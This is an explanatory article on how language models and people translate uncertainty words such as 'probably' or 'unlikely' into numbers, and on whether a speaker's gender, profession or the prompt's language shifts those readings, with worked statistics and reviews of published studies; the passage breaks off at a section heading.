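# How the speaker's identity and the prompt's language change the numbers language models give to uncertainty words

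## Uncertainty words and how their numerical meaning is measured

An uncertainty word is a word or phrase that expresses how likely something is without giving a number, such as "probably", "unlikely", "almost certain" or "we doubt". Intelligence analysts, and the computer scientists who borrowed the idea from them, often call it a "word of estimative probability". Most people can put a percentage on such a word, though not all choose the same one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it too. The number from 0 to 100 that a person or a model attaches to the word is its reading. The term also covers the spread of numbers when many people answer, or when one model answers many times.

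Researchers have started to test whether a model gives an uncertainty word the same number when the speaker is a woman instead of a man, or a doctor instead of a layman, or when the prompt (the text the model receives) is in Chinese instead of English. A shift is a change in that number when the speaker or language changes but the word does not. There is still little direct evidence on shifts, and it is hard to judge without knowing where the numbers come from and how far models differ from people when the speaker and language stay the same.

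### From a word to a number

Interest in the numerical meaning of uncertainty words goes back to a misunderstanding inside the US government. In March 1951 the CIA's estimators wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalled that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between.

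Researchers today measure a reading much as Kent did with his colleagues. They show a sentence containing an uncertainty word, ask how probable the event is, and record the number. With people, they build a distribution by asking many respondents. In the survey behind the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words Dataset*, students imagined hearing that it was "almost certain it will rain tomorrow" and gave a percentage, then did the same for other phrases.

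A model is a single respondent, so researchers have to question it many times to collect a range of answers. For *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) wrote 15 templates, which are everyday sentences with a blank for the uncertainty word, and collected one answer per template. Other researchers send the same prompt repeatedly and rely on randomness in the model's output to vary the answers.

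The spread of a human distribution shows how much people disagree. The spread of a distribution over templates shows how much one model's answer moves when the topic changes, for example from a film festival to a military airfield, and the spread over repeats shows how randomly the model picks its next word. All three look the same on a chart, but a paper that reports a model's readings as "narrower" than those of humans is comparing widths that have different causes.

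The wording of the question can also affect the number a model gives. Tang and colleagues gave the model a statement such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked what it thought the probability was that they would. If the model takes this question literally, it may mix in its own opinion about the launch. One could instead ask what the speaker meant, or show the word alone, without a sentence. Belém and colleagues (2024) found that models give the same word a higher number when they believe the statement is true, and that this effect is much stronger in models than in people.

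### The human benchmarks

A human benchmark is a set of human readings against which researchers compare a model's readings. Researchers often use Kent's scale as one, although strictly it contains no readings. Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first assigned odds to eleven phrases, then decided that eleven steps were much too fine for the evidence they had. They started again from the numbers and kept five steps between impossibility and certainty, each with a margin in percentage points: 93% (±6) for "almost certain", 75% (±12) for "probable", 50% (±10) for "chances about even", 30% (±10) for "probably not" and 7% (±5) for "almost certainly not".

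Kent recounts that two men drew up his chart of words and numbers, and that many colleagues laughed at it. Tang and colleagues write instead that he mapped the words through carefully constructed surveys. Kent's numbers show how he wanted analysts to use the words, not how analysts understood them. The CIA did study the latter, and Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

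The model studies draw most directly on a much newer benchmark. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019) presents a survey that Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider ran among his social media contacts. The 123 respondents, mainly undergraduates, each put a number on 17 phrases. The table shows some of their answers beside Kent's scale, with Kent's synonyms at the steps where he placed them.

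| Phrase | Kent's proposed value (range) | University of Illinois survey, median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93 (87–99) | 95 | 90–98 |
| Probable | 75 (63–87) | 70 | 60–75 |
| Likely | 75 (63–87) | 70 | 65–75 |
| About even | 50 (40–60) | 50 | 50–50 |
| Probably not | 30 (20–40) | 25 | 15–30 |
| We doubt | 30 (20–40) | 20 | 10–30 |
| Unlikely | 30 (20–40) | 20 | 10–30 |
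| Improbable | 30 (20–40) | 10 | 5–22.5 |

The students' numbers match Kent's well only in the top half of the scale. Kent treated "improbable" and "probably not" as interchangeable, but the students rated them 15 points apart. Kent himself was not fully consistent, since in a note to readers he explained "unlikely" as about one chance in four. Knowing the scale also does not seem to make people use it. Fagen-Ulmschneider recounts an earlier study in which 23 NATO officers read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". The officers knew Kent's scale, but their answers did not follow it.

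People also tend to round their answers to multiples of 5. In the Illinois survey, 85.8% of the 2,091 answers ended in 0 or 5. Kucharski later ran an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave readings of 19 phrases. More than half of their estimates were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5 (*There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). A 5-point gap between a human median and a model's median can therefore be a single rounding step.

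An early study of models, *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022), treated the median Illinois answer for each word as its agreed value. It tested whether a model preferred a sentence with a fitting word to one whose word was at least 40 points off. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored between 46% and 50%, where guessing gives 50%, while two human annotators scored about 90% or better. Using only the median simplifies the test but discards the disagreement among the answers, which for some words is more informative than the median.

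In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) collected the average numerical readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly, even though the studies differed in their questions, instructions and contexts. "Possible" was an exception, and it is the standard example of an uncertainty word that different people use to mean distinctly different things.

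Their new data came from the science writers. *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions*, the archived version of that survey, reports that the writers also gave the upper and lower limits they expected their readers to set. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz checked the method by having people give a number for a word, a range for a word, and suitable words for a number. The three procedures agreed closely. They also found that "likely" sits closer to 50% than "unlikely" does, and that the same holds for most such pairs.

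### Comparing two sets of readings

In an invented example, a model puts a number on "likely" ten times when the speaker is a man and ten times when the speaker is a woman. For the man, it answers 70 six times, 75 three times and 80 once. For the woman, it answers 70 once, 75 three times and 80 six times.

The median difference is the gap between the two groups' middle values, or medians. Here the medians are 70 and 80, so the difference is 10 percentage points. This is the easiest figure to interpret, and occasional extreme answers have little effect on it. But two very different distributions can share a median. For example, if everyone in one group says 50 and the other group splits evenly between 20 and 80, the median difference is zero.

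Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the whole distributions. One sorts the readings into bins (Tang and colleagues used 20 bins, each 5 points wide) and works out the share of readings in each. If P(i) is the share of the first set that falls in bin i, and Q(i) the share of the second set, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) ).

The KL divergence is the average penalty for expecting the readings to follow Q when they follow P. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. In the example, with natural logarithms, it is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.90.

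That number has no unit and doesn't show whose answers were higher. It also ignores how far apart the answers are, because the formula treats the bins as labels. If the woman's six answers of 80 and the man's one answer of 80 had all been 10, the divergence would still be 0.90. Small samples are also a problem, because fifteen readings can fill at most 15 of 20 bins, and the formula divides by zero wherever P has readings and Q has none. Researchers then have to put a small value in the empty bin, and the result depends on which value they choose.

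The Brunner-Munzel test uses a more intuitive measure: how often a reading drawn at random from the second set is higher than one drawn at random from the first. In the example's 100 possible pairings, the woman's reading is higher in 72, the man's is higher in 7, and 21 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 0.825, where 0.5 would mean that neither side tends to be higher. The test then estimates how often chance would produce a value this far from 0.5, which here is less than one time in a hundred.

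Tang and colleagues' 2024 preprint used the Mann-Whitney test, which is closely related to Brunner-Munzel and counts the same pairings. In its usual form, Mann-Whitney assumes that the two distributions have the same shape when there is no real difference between them. Brunner-Munzel does not, which is useful here because a model will often give nearly the same number every time while people's answers spread over 20 or 30 points. Neither test measures the size of a difference. With enough readings, even a one-point gap will be statistically significant, so a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if chance alone were at work) should be reported with the median difference.

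### Speaker, subject, asker and assigned role

In the sentence "She probably takes the bus," the woman is the subject, the person the sentence is about. The speaker, the person who uses the uncertainty word, is unnamed. An experiment that swaps "she" for "he" therefore doesn't test how the model treats women's uncertainty, though it would be natural to describe it that way.

In the sentence "Maria believes it is probable that it will rain," Maria is the speaker because the judgement is hers, and the sentence is about the weather. If the model's number changes when Maria is replaced with Mark, the change concerns whose judgement it is. If the number changes when "she" becomes "he" in a sentence about someone taking the bus, the model may just have learned from its training text that men and women take the bus at different rates. That change would not show whether the model discounts what women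 say. The speaker can also be the person the sentence is about, as when Maria says that she will probably be late.

Besides the speaker, a prompt can describe two other people. One is the asker, the user who types the question. If a nurse tells the model about her job and then asks what a colleague meant by "unlikely", she is the asker and the colleague is the speaker. The other is a person the model is told to play, as in "You are an experienced physician". In a survey of people, assigning a role would be most like replacing the respondent, whereas changing the speaker would be like asking the same respondent about somebody else's words.

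Published descriptions blur these roles. Tang and colleagues' abstract mentions "gendered roles", but their templates only use "she" or "he" as the subject. Belém and colleagues did ask about a speaker's stated confidence. Applying results about one role to another requires an argument.

### How models read the words with no speaker at all

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic provide a recent baseline for prompts that name no speaker or subject. They tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and small open models such as Mistral-7B, on eleven words from "impossible" to "certain". The English prompts gave each word without a surrounding sentence and asked the model to estimate the probability that "the event described by the word" would happen. The prompts also explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant, because some models had reversed the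 scale in preliminary runs. One version asked for only a number, and the other also asked for a reason of three or four sentences. Each model answered each version ten times per word.

With the bare-number prompt, the models as a group ranked the words in the same order as Mosteller and Youtz's human averages. Their answers hardly varied for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap between the models and people was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people.

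That gap is less serious than it looks, because 37 is an average over people who disagree about "possible". Some read it as near zero and others as near 50, and a model that answers 50 may simply agree with the second group. Kent described both usages in 1964: "possible" can mean only that a thing is neither certain nor ruled out, or it can mean low odds, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent.

Most models also give "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do, which the paper's abstract presents as a bias affecting negative words. But the results in the body show that models also rate "likely" and "probable" too high, and the upward gap is statistically significant for both groups of words. The extra inflation for the negative words averaged 2.1 points (median 0.9) with the bare-number prompt, which was borderline significant, and it was not significant with the explanation prompt.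 Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive. It is safer to say that models rate nearly every word between the fixed points somewhat higher than people do, and perhaps inflate the negative words slightly more.

In their figures, the average human readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, not the 100 that perfectly symmetrical words would give. This is the asymmetry that Reagan and colleagues had noticed. The models' averages add up to almost 96, about 11 points more than the human total. The models' total is also higher for "probable" and "improbable", by about 7 points, and for "very likely" and "very unlikely", by about 3.

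Asking for a reason usually made each model's answers vary less. For "very unlikely", this was true of every model whose answers had varied much. But the answers did not move closer to people's, and in some respects the models moved further from one another. For "possible", the answers of several of the larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, varied much more. These models may have reasoned their way to one meaning on some occasions and to the other on others, but this is a guess, because Petridis and colleagues did not test whether the answers formed two separate clusters.

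Some of the added variation came from confused answers. GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest of its family, sometimes answered 50 for "impossible" and once justified an answer of 90. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, estimated how likely anyone would be to type the prompt. The prompt also listed the number before the reason, so a model that filled in the fields in that order, without reasoning first, would have justified a figure it had already given.

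Another experiment by Petridis and colleagues helps show how far to trust any single reading. They gave each model a number, asked for a fitting word, and then asked in a fresh query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. A model that always answered 50 would miss by 25 on average. Some error is unavoidable, since a model that uses only k different numbers must miss by at least 25/k on average. GPT-5.5 used 15 numbers, so this accounts for just 1.7 of its 4.5 points. Mistral-7B missed by 27 on average, and its answers had no statistically detectable connection to the original numbers.

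Model size seems to be part of the reason, since the larger model in a family usually did better. With enough repeats, an apparent five-point shift between two speakers would be worth taking seriously in GPT-5.5, but in a model like Mistral-7B it could easily be noise. Petridis and colleagues collected ten answers per word, which is a small sample, and used the same wording of the instruction for all of them.

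## Three explanations of a shift: bias, meaning or measurement

A model might assign "probably" a 70 when Mark says it and a 75 when Maria does. The model may have learned a stereotype and applied it to a word that both use in the same way. Or men and women may use the word differently, in which case a good listener would make the same adjustment. The gap may also come from the test sentences and disappear with a different set.

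In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) described his experiments with Tang and Shen for a general audience. He attributed the change between "he" and "she" to biases in the training data, but suggested that the change between English and Chinese might reflect real differences in how people express and understand uncertainty. He may be right about both, but the experiments can't settle it. Each comparison yields two sets of numbers from a model, and a prejudice can produce exactly the same numbers as a sensible adjustment.

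### Learned bias

One explanation is that the model has learned a bias from its training text. A model learns uncertainty words by predicting text, so it also picks up whatever tends to accompany them, including who is speaking and how others respond. If the training text often shows people doubting or correcting women, the model could give a lower number to "Maria believes it is probable" than to the same sentence about Mark, even though Maria and Mark mean the same thing by "probable".

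There is some evidence that training text is skewed in relevant ways. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted percentages and uncertainty words in several kinds of text. The number 100 was very common in newspapers, which often quote people who are absolutely certain, while 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Words that were frequent in these texts also tended to be frequent in the answers of commercial models, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. The companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot confirm that the models learned from these texts.

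Ulmer and colleagues also put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different imagined relationships, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect trying to dispel an interrogator's suspicion. The social setting alone changed how the models expressed their confidence and how well that confidence matched their accuracy. But the models were playing a role and choosing their own words, which is a different task from interpreting someone else's "probably".

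Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024) come closer to that task in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, because they asked models what a named speaker believed. The six models that agreed best with people still gave numbers that were 7 points higher on average when they treated the statement as true. Belém and colleagues warn that a model's other biases could affect its numbers in a similar way. For example, a model that treats women as less credible on engineering could give a lower number to a woman engineer's "probably".

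This makes bias a plausible cause of shifts, but that remains an inference. Kejriwal's article cites no examination of the training text. It also describes the estimates for "she" as "more rigid", which need not mean lower, whereas a stereotype of women as unsure would most naturally change the level of the numbers. The rigidity would need another explanation, perhaps that the training text shows "she" in a narrower range of situations. In the 2024 preprint, Tang and colleagues also report that the models differed from human readings in much the same way for gendered and neutral sentences.

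### Flaws of measurement

A shift needs explaining only if it also appears in sentences other than those used to measure it. Researchers who measured other kinds of gender bias ran into this problem before ChatGPT came out. They also used templates, swapping "he" for "she" or one name for another and comparing the model's outputs.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh reworded templates from earlier bias tests without changing their content (*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, 2022). They ran the old and new versions on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. In one task, the model judged whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative emotion. Of 40 reworded templates, 13 gave a different result for gender bias than the original. In nine cases a significant difference in favour of men disappeared, in three a difference appeared where there had been none, and in one the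 direction reversed.

The results of another task varied much more. With the pattern "[person] is [trait]", RoBERTa linked about 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. When Seshadri and colleagues changed "is" to "was", the share rose to about 67%, and when they changed it to "can be described as", it fell to 6%. Anyone who had tested only one of these patterns would have formed a firm and quite possibly wrong idea of the model's gender associations.

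Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, found the same fragility when they compared models. One of their datasets was WinoGender, a set of sentences in which a model has to decide whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model's choice changes when "he" becomes "she". They made edits that should not matter, such as replacing "future payments" with "upcoming payments" or adding a clause saying that someone had just returned from the beach. One model looked less biased than another on the original sentences but more biased after certain edits.

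They also showed that a test's results can be unstable even when its wording stays the same. From a second benchmark, built from sentences about occupations, they drew 100 random subsets, each with a tenth of the occupation words. The scores of three models overlapped so much that the models' ranking depended heavily on which subset was used.

These results come from older and much smaller models, so they don't show that a current chatbot is equally sensitive to a change of tense. They also don't show that every measured bias is an illusion. In the emotion task, 27 of the 40 rewordings didn't change the verdict and only one reversed it, and a verdict can change from "significant" to "not significant" when the underlying difference barely changes. Poorly chosen sentences can also hide a real bias, as Selvam and colleagues point out, so a test that finds no shift deserves as much suspicion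 as one that does.

When an experiment uses few sentences, chance can produce a gap between the numbers a model gives an uncertainty word for men and for women. Suppose those numbers vary from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an experimenter writes 15 sentences about men, as many as Tang and colleagues used, and a separate 15 about women. Chance alone would produce a gap of 5 points or more between the two averages nearly one time in five. Using the same 15 sentences for both and comparing them pair by pair removes much of this noise.

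Changing the prompt's language doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because the rest of the sentence and the instruction to the model change along with the uncertainty word. The translator also has to pick one Chinese expression for "likely" when several might do, and a different choice could give a different number. An apparent effect of the prompt language may therefore come from one particular translation.

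### Real differences in meaning

The remaining explanation is that the model is right to change its answer. Belém and colleagues raise this possibility for Chinese when they discuss the limits of their study, which used English words and respondents in the United States. They present no Chinese data, but note that "probable" and "very likely" may differ significantly in meaning between English and Chinese, and that this "may suffice to explain" why GPT-4's readings under Chinese prompts differed from American ones. If so, a model that gave the Chinese word the English number would be making a mistake.

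Meaning also varies within a language. In their survey of research on people, Ulmer and colleagues report that individuals differ in the words they choose, but each is usually consistent. Speakers hedge more when they address someone of higher status, sometimes out of politeness rather than doubt. Readers also take the severity of the event into account. In one experiment, they thought "possible" indicated a higher chance when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Since human readers adjust to circumstances, a model that never did so would imitate them poorly.

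Probability theory can state exactly when an adjustment for the speaker is correct. Let p be the chance the speaker has in mind, w the word and s the speaker. The probability that speaker s has p in mind and says w can be written in two ways:

P(p | s) · P(w | p, s) = P(w | s) · P(p | w, s).

The listener wants the last term, the probability of each p given the word and the speaker. Since P(w | s) is the same whatever p is, dividing by it only rescales the result, which leaves

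P(p | w, s) ∝ P(w | p, s) · P(p | s).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener calculates the right-hand side for every possible p, then scales the results to add up to 1. The first factor is the speaker's habit of using the word, and the second is how often the speaker has each value of p in mind to begin with.

Suppose the true chance of an event is either 60% or 90%, the two are equally likely beforehand, and the speaker knows which it is. A cautious speaker says "probably" in 20% of the 60% cases and 80% of the 90% cases. The probability of a 60% case in which the speaker says "probably" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and for a 90% case it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A listener who hears "probably" should therefore give the 60% case a probability of 0.2 and the 90% case 0.8, and expect a chance of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%. A confident speaker with the opposite habits says "probably" in 80%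 of the 60% cases and 20% of the 90% cases, which gives 66%.

A cautious speaker saves "probably" for stronger cases, so the word indicates a higher probability when they use it. This gives a rough way of telling an adjustment from a prejudice. If a model has learned that women are more cautious speakers in this sense, it should give their "probably" a higher number than men's. A lower number would look more like doubt about the women themselves.

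The test is only rough because the other factor, how often each chance comes up, can also change the number. Suppose the cautious speaker usually deals with uncertain matters, so that the chance is 90% only a quarter of the time. The same "probably" now stands for about 77%, although the speaker uses the word exactly as before. This is also the factor that matters when only the subject of the sentence changes, as in the earlier example of men and women who take the bus.

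### Listeners who learn a speaker's habits

People seem to follow something like this rule. Schuster and Degen (2020), in *I know what you're probably going to say*, tested it with pictures of a gumball machine that stood too high for a child to see into. The child asks for, say, a blue gumball, and an adult answers "You might get a blue one" or "You'll probably get a blue one". The adult can see the share of blue gumballs in the machine, and so knows the true chance of getting one.

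Schuster and Degen first asked 420 people which answers they expected from an adult they didn't know. Expectations varied widely: one participant expected "probably" only when more than 75% of the gumballs had the right colour, while another preferred it to "might" from just above 50%. The answers also depended on the options on the screen. People accepted "might" for a wider range of chances when the alternative was a plain "You'll get a blue one" than when it was "probably". Schuster and Degen conclude that a single experiment of this kind is a weak basis for general claims about a word. The same applies to prompts that offer a model a list of words to choose from.

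In the next experiment, 80 new participants each watched 20 short videos of either a confident or a cautious speaker. In ten videos, 60% of the gumballs had the colour the child wanted. The confident speaker described these cases with "probably" and the cautious one with "might". Afterwards, participants who had watched the confident speaker expected "probably" over a wider range of chances than the other group did. The confident speaker had also said "probably" more often, so participants might just have learned which word the speaker preferred. Schuster and Degen therefore repeated the experiment with both words used equally often, and the difference between the groups was smaller but still significant.

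These two experiments measured what people expected a speaker to say, and a third measured how people interpreted the speaker's words. After watching similar videos, another 80 people heard the speaker say "might" or "probably" and distributed ten coins over nine machines to show which machine they thought the speaker had seen. Those who had watched the cautious speaker inferred higher chances from both words, as the rule predicts. The reported test statistics correspond to gaps of about 1.3 standard deviations for "might" and 0.9 for "probably", large effects for 25 short videos.

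Listeners can learn from such videos both the range of chances that a speaker's word covers and which words the speaker likes to use. If a speaker considers "probably" correct from 75% and "almost certainly" from 95%, her "probably" suggests a chance between 75% and 95%, because above that she would have used the stronger phrase. But if she dislikes saying "almost certainly", her "probably" may mean anything from 75% up, though the word covers the same range as before. Schuster and Degen built computer models of listeners who learn one of these things, both or neither. The model that learned both accounted for 93% of the variation in the average coin answers, against about 89% for each model that learned only one and 66% for the model that learned neither.

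Each participant in these experiments saw only one speaker, so people might have adapted to the situation rather than to the speaker. In *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* (2019), Schuster and Degen showed 104 people both a man and a woman, one cautious and the other confident. Participants formed different expectations of the two speakers, but the effect was much weaker than with a single speaker (0.49 standard deviations against 1.26). Whether the man or the woman was the cautious one made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that a speaker's gender doesn't bias human listeners, because the experiment was not designed to detect a small gender effect and measured which words participants expected, not how they interpreted them.

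In an earlier run, a programming error caused the software to show each participant two speakers with the same habits. These participants adapted considerably more than those who saw two contrasting speakers. Listeners apparently apply some of what they learn about one speaker to the next in the same setting.

### From one speaker to a group

These experiments are good evidence that people adjust to individuals they have observed, but not that anyone should adjust to a name or a pronoun. The participants had seen 20 or more examples of how a speaker used the words, whereas a model given the sentence "Maria believes it is probable that it will rain" has no examples of Maria's usage. It has only her name, which allows a guess at her gender and, from that, perhaps at how she uses the words.

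The worked example shows how useful such a guess is. Suppose that 60% of group A are cautious speakers and 40% are confident ones, and that the proportions are reversed in group B. The groups would differ clearly, but a listener who knows only a speaker's group would still have to average over the two kinds of speaker.

| What the listener knows | Says "probably" when the chance is 60% | Says "probably" when the chance is 90% | Correct reading |
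|---|---|---|---|
| A cautious speaker | 20% | 80% | 84 |
| A confident speaker | 80% | 20% | 66 |
| Somebody from group A | 44% | 56% | 76.8 |
| Somebody from group B | 56% | 44% | 73.2 |
| Nothing about the speaker | 50% | 50% | 75 |

The known individuals differ by 18 points, but the groups differ by only 3.6, and using the group label barely improves accuracy. A listener who reads everyone's "probably" as 75 is off by 9 points on average, while one who adjusts for the speaker's group is off by about 8.6. The adjustment makes the reading less accurate for the 40% of group A who are confident speakers.

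A little direct evidence about the speaker is far more informative. If the listener has once seen a member of group A say "probably" about a 60% chance, the correct reading of that person's "probably" falls from 76.8 to about 71. After two such observations, it falls to 67.5. For a member of group B with the same record it is 66.7, so the speaker's group then makes little difference.

### Accuracy and equal treatment

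There is a serious argument for taking even a small gain in accuracy. Giving everyone the same number does not treat everyone equally well. In the example, a fixed reading of 75 is on average 1.8 points too low for group A and 1.8 points too high for group B. If the members of group A are warning that a machine part will probably fail, the listener will routinely underrate their warnings. A defender of accuracy can say that the listener owes it to people to understand what they mean, and that ignoring a known difference in usage misunderstands them.

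The argument for equal treatment is that, without it, a confident speaker in group A gets the wrong number because of how other people in her group talk. She probably doesn't know that this is happening and can't correct it. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging individuals by their group's average, even if that average is right. With a widely used model, the same small error recurs in every conversation, always in the same direction for her, so it never averages out.

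A model may also get the group average wrong. It learns from text, where some of the speech attributed to women was written by novelists. If women appear more often in one kind of text and men in another, a difference between newspapers and novels could show up in the model as a difference between men and women. The uneven distribution that Ulmer and colleagues found across kinds of text makes this a realistic danger, although they did not look at gender.

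The argument that a shift is accurate is much stronger for language than for gender. People who write Chinese share conventions about what its words mean, and a Chinese prompt indicates that those conventions apply. No such convention requires women and men to use "probably" differently. Few people would call it unfair for a model to read a Chinese word differently from its usual English translation, but the size of the difference would still have to match how Chinese speakers use the word.

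Defending a shift between groups as accurate requires evidence about P(w | p, s), meaning which words members of each group choose when the chance is known and the same for all. An experiment could collect this evidence by showing men and women the same gumball machines and recording what they say. Even proof that women say "probably" more often than men would not by itself justify giving the word a different number. If the cautious speaker in the example used "probably" half as often, in 10% and 40% of the cases instead of 20% and 80%, the correct reading would still be 84.

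Surveys of listeners would not be enough to separate bias from meaning either. If people give a lower number to a woman's "probably", women may use the word for less likely events, or the respondents may discount what women say. A model that matched such a survey perfectly could be reproducing the respondents' prejudice.

The evidence would also have to come from the kind of conversation the model is used in, and show how much the groups overlap, because the overlap determines how large a shift the label can justify. The label's effect should shrink as the model sees more of the speaker's own words. If a model has read a page of Maria's past forecasts and their outcomes, but still interprets her next "probably" differently when her name is changed to Mark, accuracy is a weak justification for the difference.

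## The speaker's profession and expertise

A listener learns more from a speaker's profession than from their first name. A doctor who says that a patient will "likely" recover has probably treated similar patients, and most people would trust her prediction over one from the patient's cousin. But she and the cousin may mean the same number by "likely", even if her predictions are right more often.

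An experiment on how a speaker's profession affects a model's reading of an uncertainty word would keep the sentence and the word the same, change only the stated profession, and ask the model what number the speaker had in mind. No published experiment appears to do this. Belém and colleagues asked models what a speaker meant, but gave their speakers no professions. Two studies from 2026 vary how a prompt attributes a claim, but they measure how far the model accepts the claim as true, not what number it gives to an uncertainty word.

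### What the speaker means and how likely the event is

Prompts often merge two questions: what probability a doctor had in mind when she said recovery was "likely", and how probable recovery is, given that she said so. Ulmer and colleagues likewise separate understanding a speaker from believing her in their survey of human communication. Following Sperber and colleagues (2010), they write that a claim's credibility depends mainly on how reliable the source seems and how plausible the content is. Neither factor needs to affect the probability the speaker has in mind.

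Suppose that the doctor and the cousin both say "likely" when they think the chance is 80%, and "unlikely" when they think it is 20%. The doctor's numbers are accurate, so 80% of the patients she calls likely to recover do recover. The cousin knows something about the case, but less, and the best estimate after hearing him lies halfway between his number and the usual recovery rate. A simple formula covers both speakers:

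event probability = base rate + r · (speaker's number − base rate).

The base rate is the share of all such patients who recover. The factor r describes how informative the speaker is, here 1 for the doctor and 0.5 for the cousin.

| Speaker and word | Number the speaker means | Event probability if 50% of patients recover | Event probability if 90% of patients recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, "likely" | 80 | 80 | 80 |
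| Cousin, "likely" | 80 | 65 | 85 |
| Doctor, "unlikely" | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cousin, "unlikely" | 20 | 35 | 55 |

The doctor and the cousin mean the same thing by each word, but a sensible listener ends up with different probabilities of recovery. When half of all patients recover, the listener gives recovery a higher probability after hearing "likely" from the doctor than from the cousin, and a lower one after hearing "unlikely" from her than from him. When 90% recover, the listener gives recovery a higher probability after hearing "likely" from the cousin, because the listener partly ignores him and stays closer to the base rate.

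If a prompt asks what a speaker means by an uncertainty word and the model instead estimates the chance of recovery, it will appear to interpret the word differently for doctors and cousins. The doctor's numbers would be further from the base rate in both directions, above it for "likely" and below it for "unlikely", which would be a sign of this error. Researchers who tested only "likely" would miss this pattern and might conclude that the model gives experts higher numbers in general.

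When a prompt reads "The doctor says recovery is likely. What is the probability of recovery?", a model can correctly take the doctor's competence into account. Its answer is then an estimate of the chance of recovery, which an experimenter could easily mistake for the meaning of "likely".

A job title also gives the listener only a starting value for r. A doctor's predictions may deserve less weight than a cousin's if the cousin has the better record. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, confident speakers persuade listeners at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedge is more resilient.

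Expertise can legitimately change the meaning of a word where a profession has fixed its vocabulary. An intelligence analyst who follows Kent's scale puts "improbable" 20 points higher than the typical student in the Illinois survey, so a model would be right to shift its estimate by that much between the two. But even NATO officers who knew the scale didn't follow it, so describing the speaker as an intelligence analyst hardly justifies the full 20 points on its own. Medicine has standardised vocabularies too. Petridis and colleagues report that people read "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" consistently enough for these expressions to form the basis of clinical and intelligence scales. The inclusion of "possible" is surprising, given how much people disagree about it.

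### Asking models what Bonnie believes

In their prompts, Belém and colleagues asked only about the speaker's meaning. Every sentence had the form "[Speaker] believes it is [expression] that [statement]", and they asked for the probability from that speaker's perspective. The speakers had ordinary first names, such as Bonnie, Gary or Silvia.

They tested people first, recruiting 100 English speakers in the United States through the survey platform Prolific. They lost one set of answers to a technical fault and dropped five participants whose answers barely followed the usual order of the expressions, which left 94. Each participant judged 28 sentences, two for each of 14 expressions ranging from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain", and answered with a multiple of 5.

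The 60 statements in this part were about things a stranger couldn't check, for example that Bonnie's boss owns a blue car or that the company will have another round of layoffs by mid-July. A reader with no opinion about the car can judge how likely the statement is only from the uncertainty word.

Belém and colleagues then gave similar prompts to ten models between April and June 2024. Four were commercial: GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT), GPT-4, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Pro. The other six were open models, the smallest with about two billion parameters. Each prompt included two solved examples, one with "impossible" and one with "certain".

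An answer's score is the percentage of human answers that match it exactly. If 30% of people read "likely" as 70, a model that answers 70 scores 30. Always choosing the most popular human answer would give an average score of 27.6. Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 scored 24.4, while individual people averaged 17.6. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than individual people, and only the small OLMo and Gemma models, at 11.1 and 8.1, did much worse.

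The score rewards the popular answer, so a person who sincerely reads "likely" as 85 loses points for being unusual. GPT-4's score therefore doesn't show that it understands "likely" better than most people do. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. For GPT-4, GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3, the middle half of the answers to a given expression spanned a range up to 13 times narrower than it did for people.

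A second measure compared average answers for each expression. Gemini's average was about 4 points from the human average, GPT-4's about 5 and an individual person's about 9, while random answers would be off by 25. This comparison also favours the models, because a model's average covers 60 statements per expression and a person's covers only two. Still, the results show that the better models of 2024 could give these words typical human numbers when the speaker was a stranger and the statement itself gave no hint of how likely it was.

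### When the model has an opinion of its own

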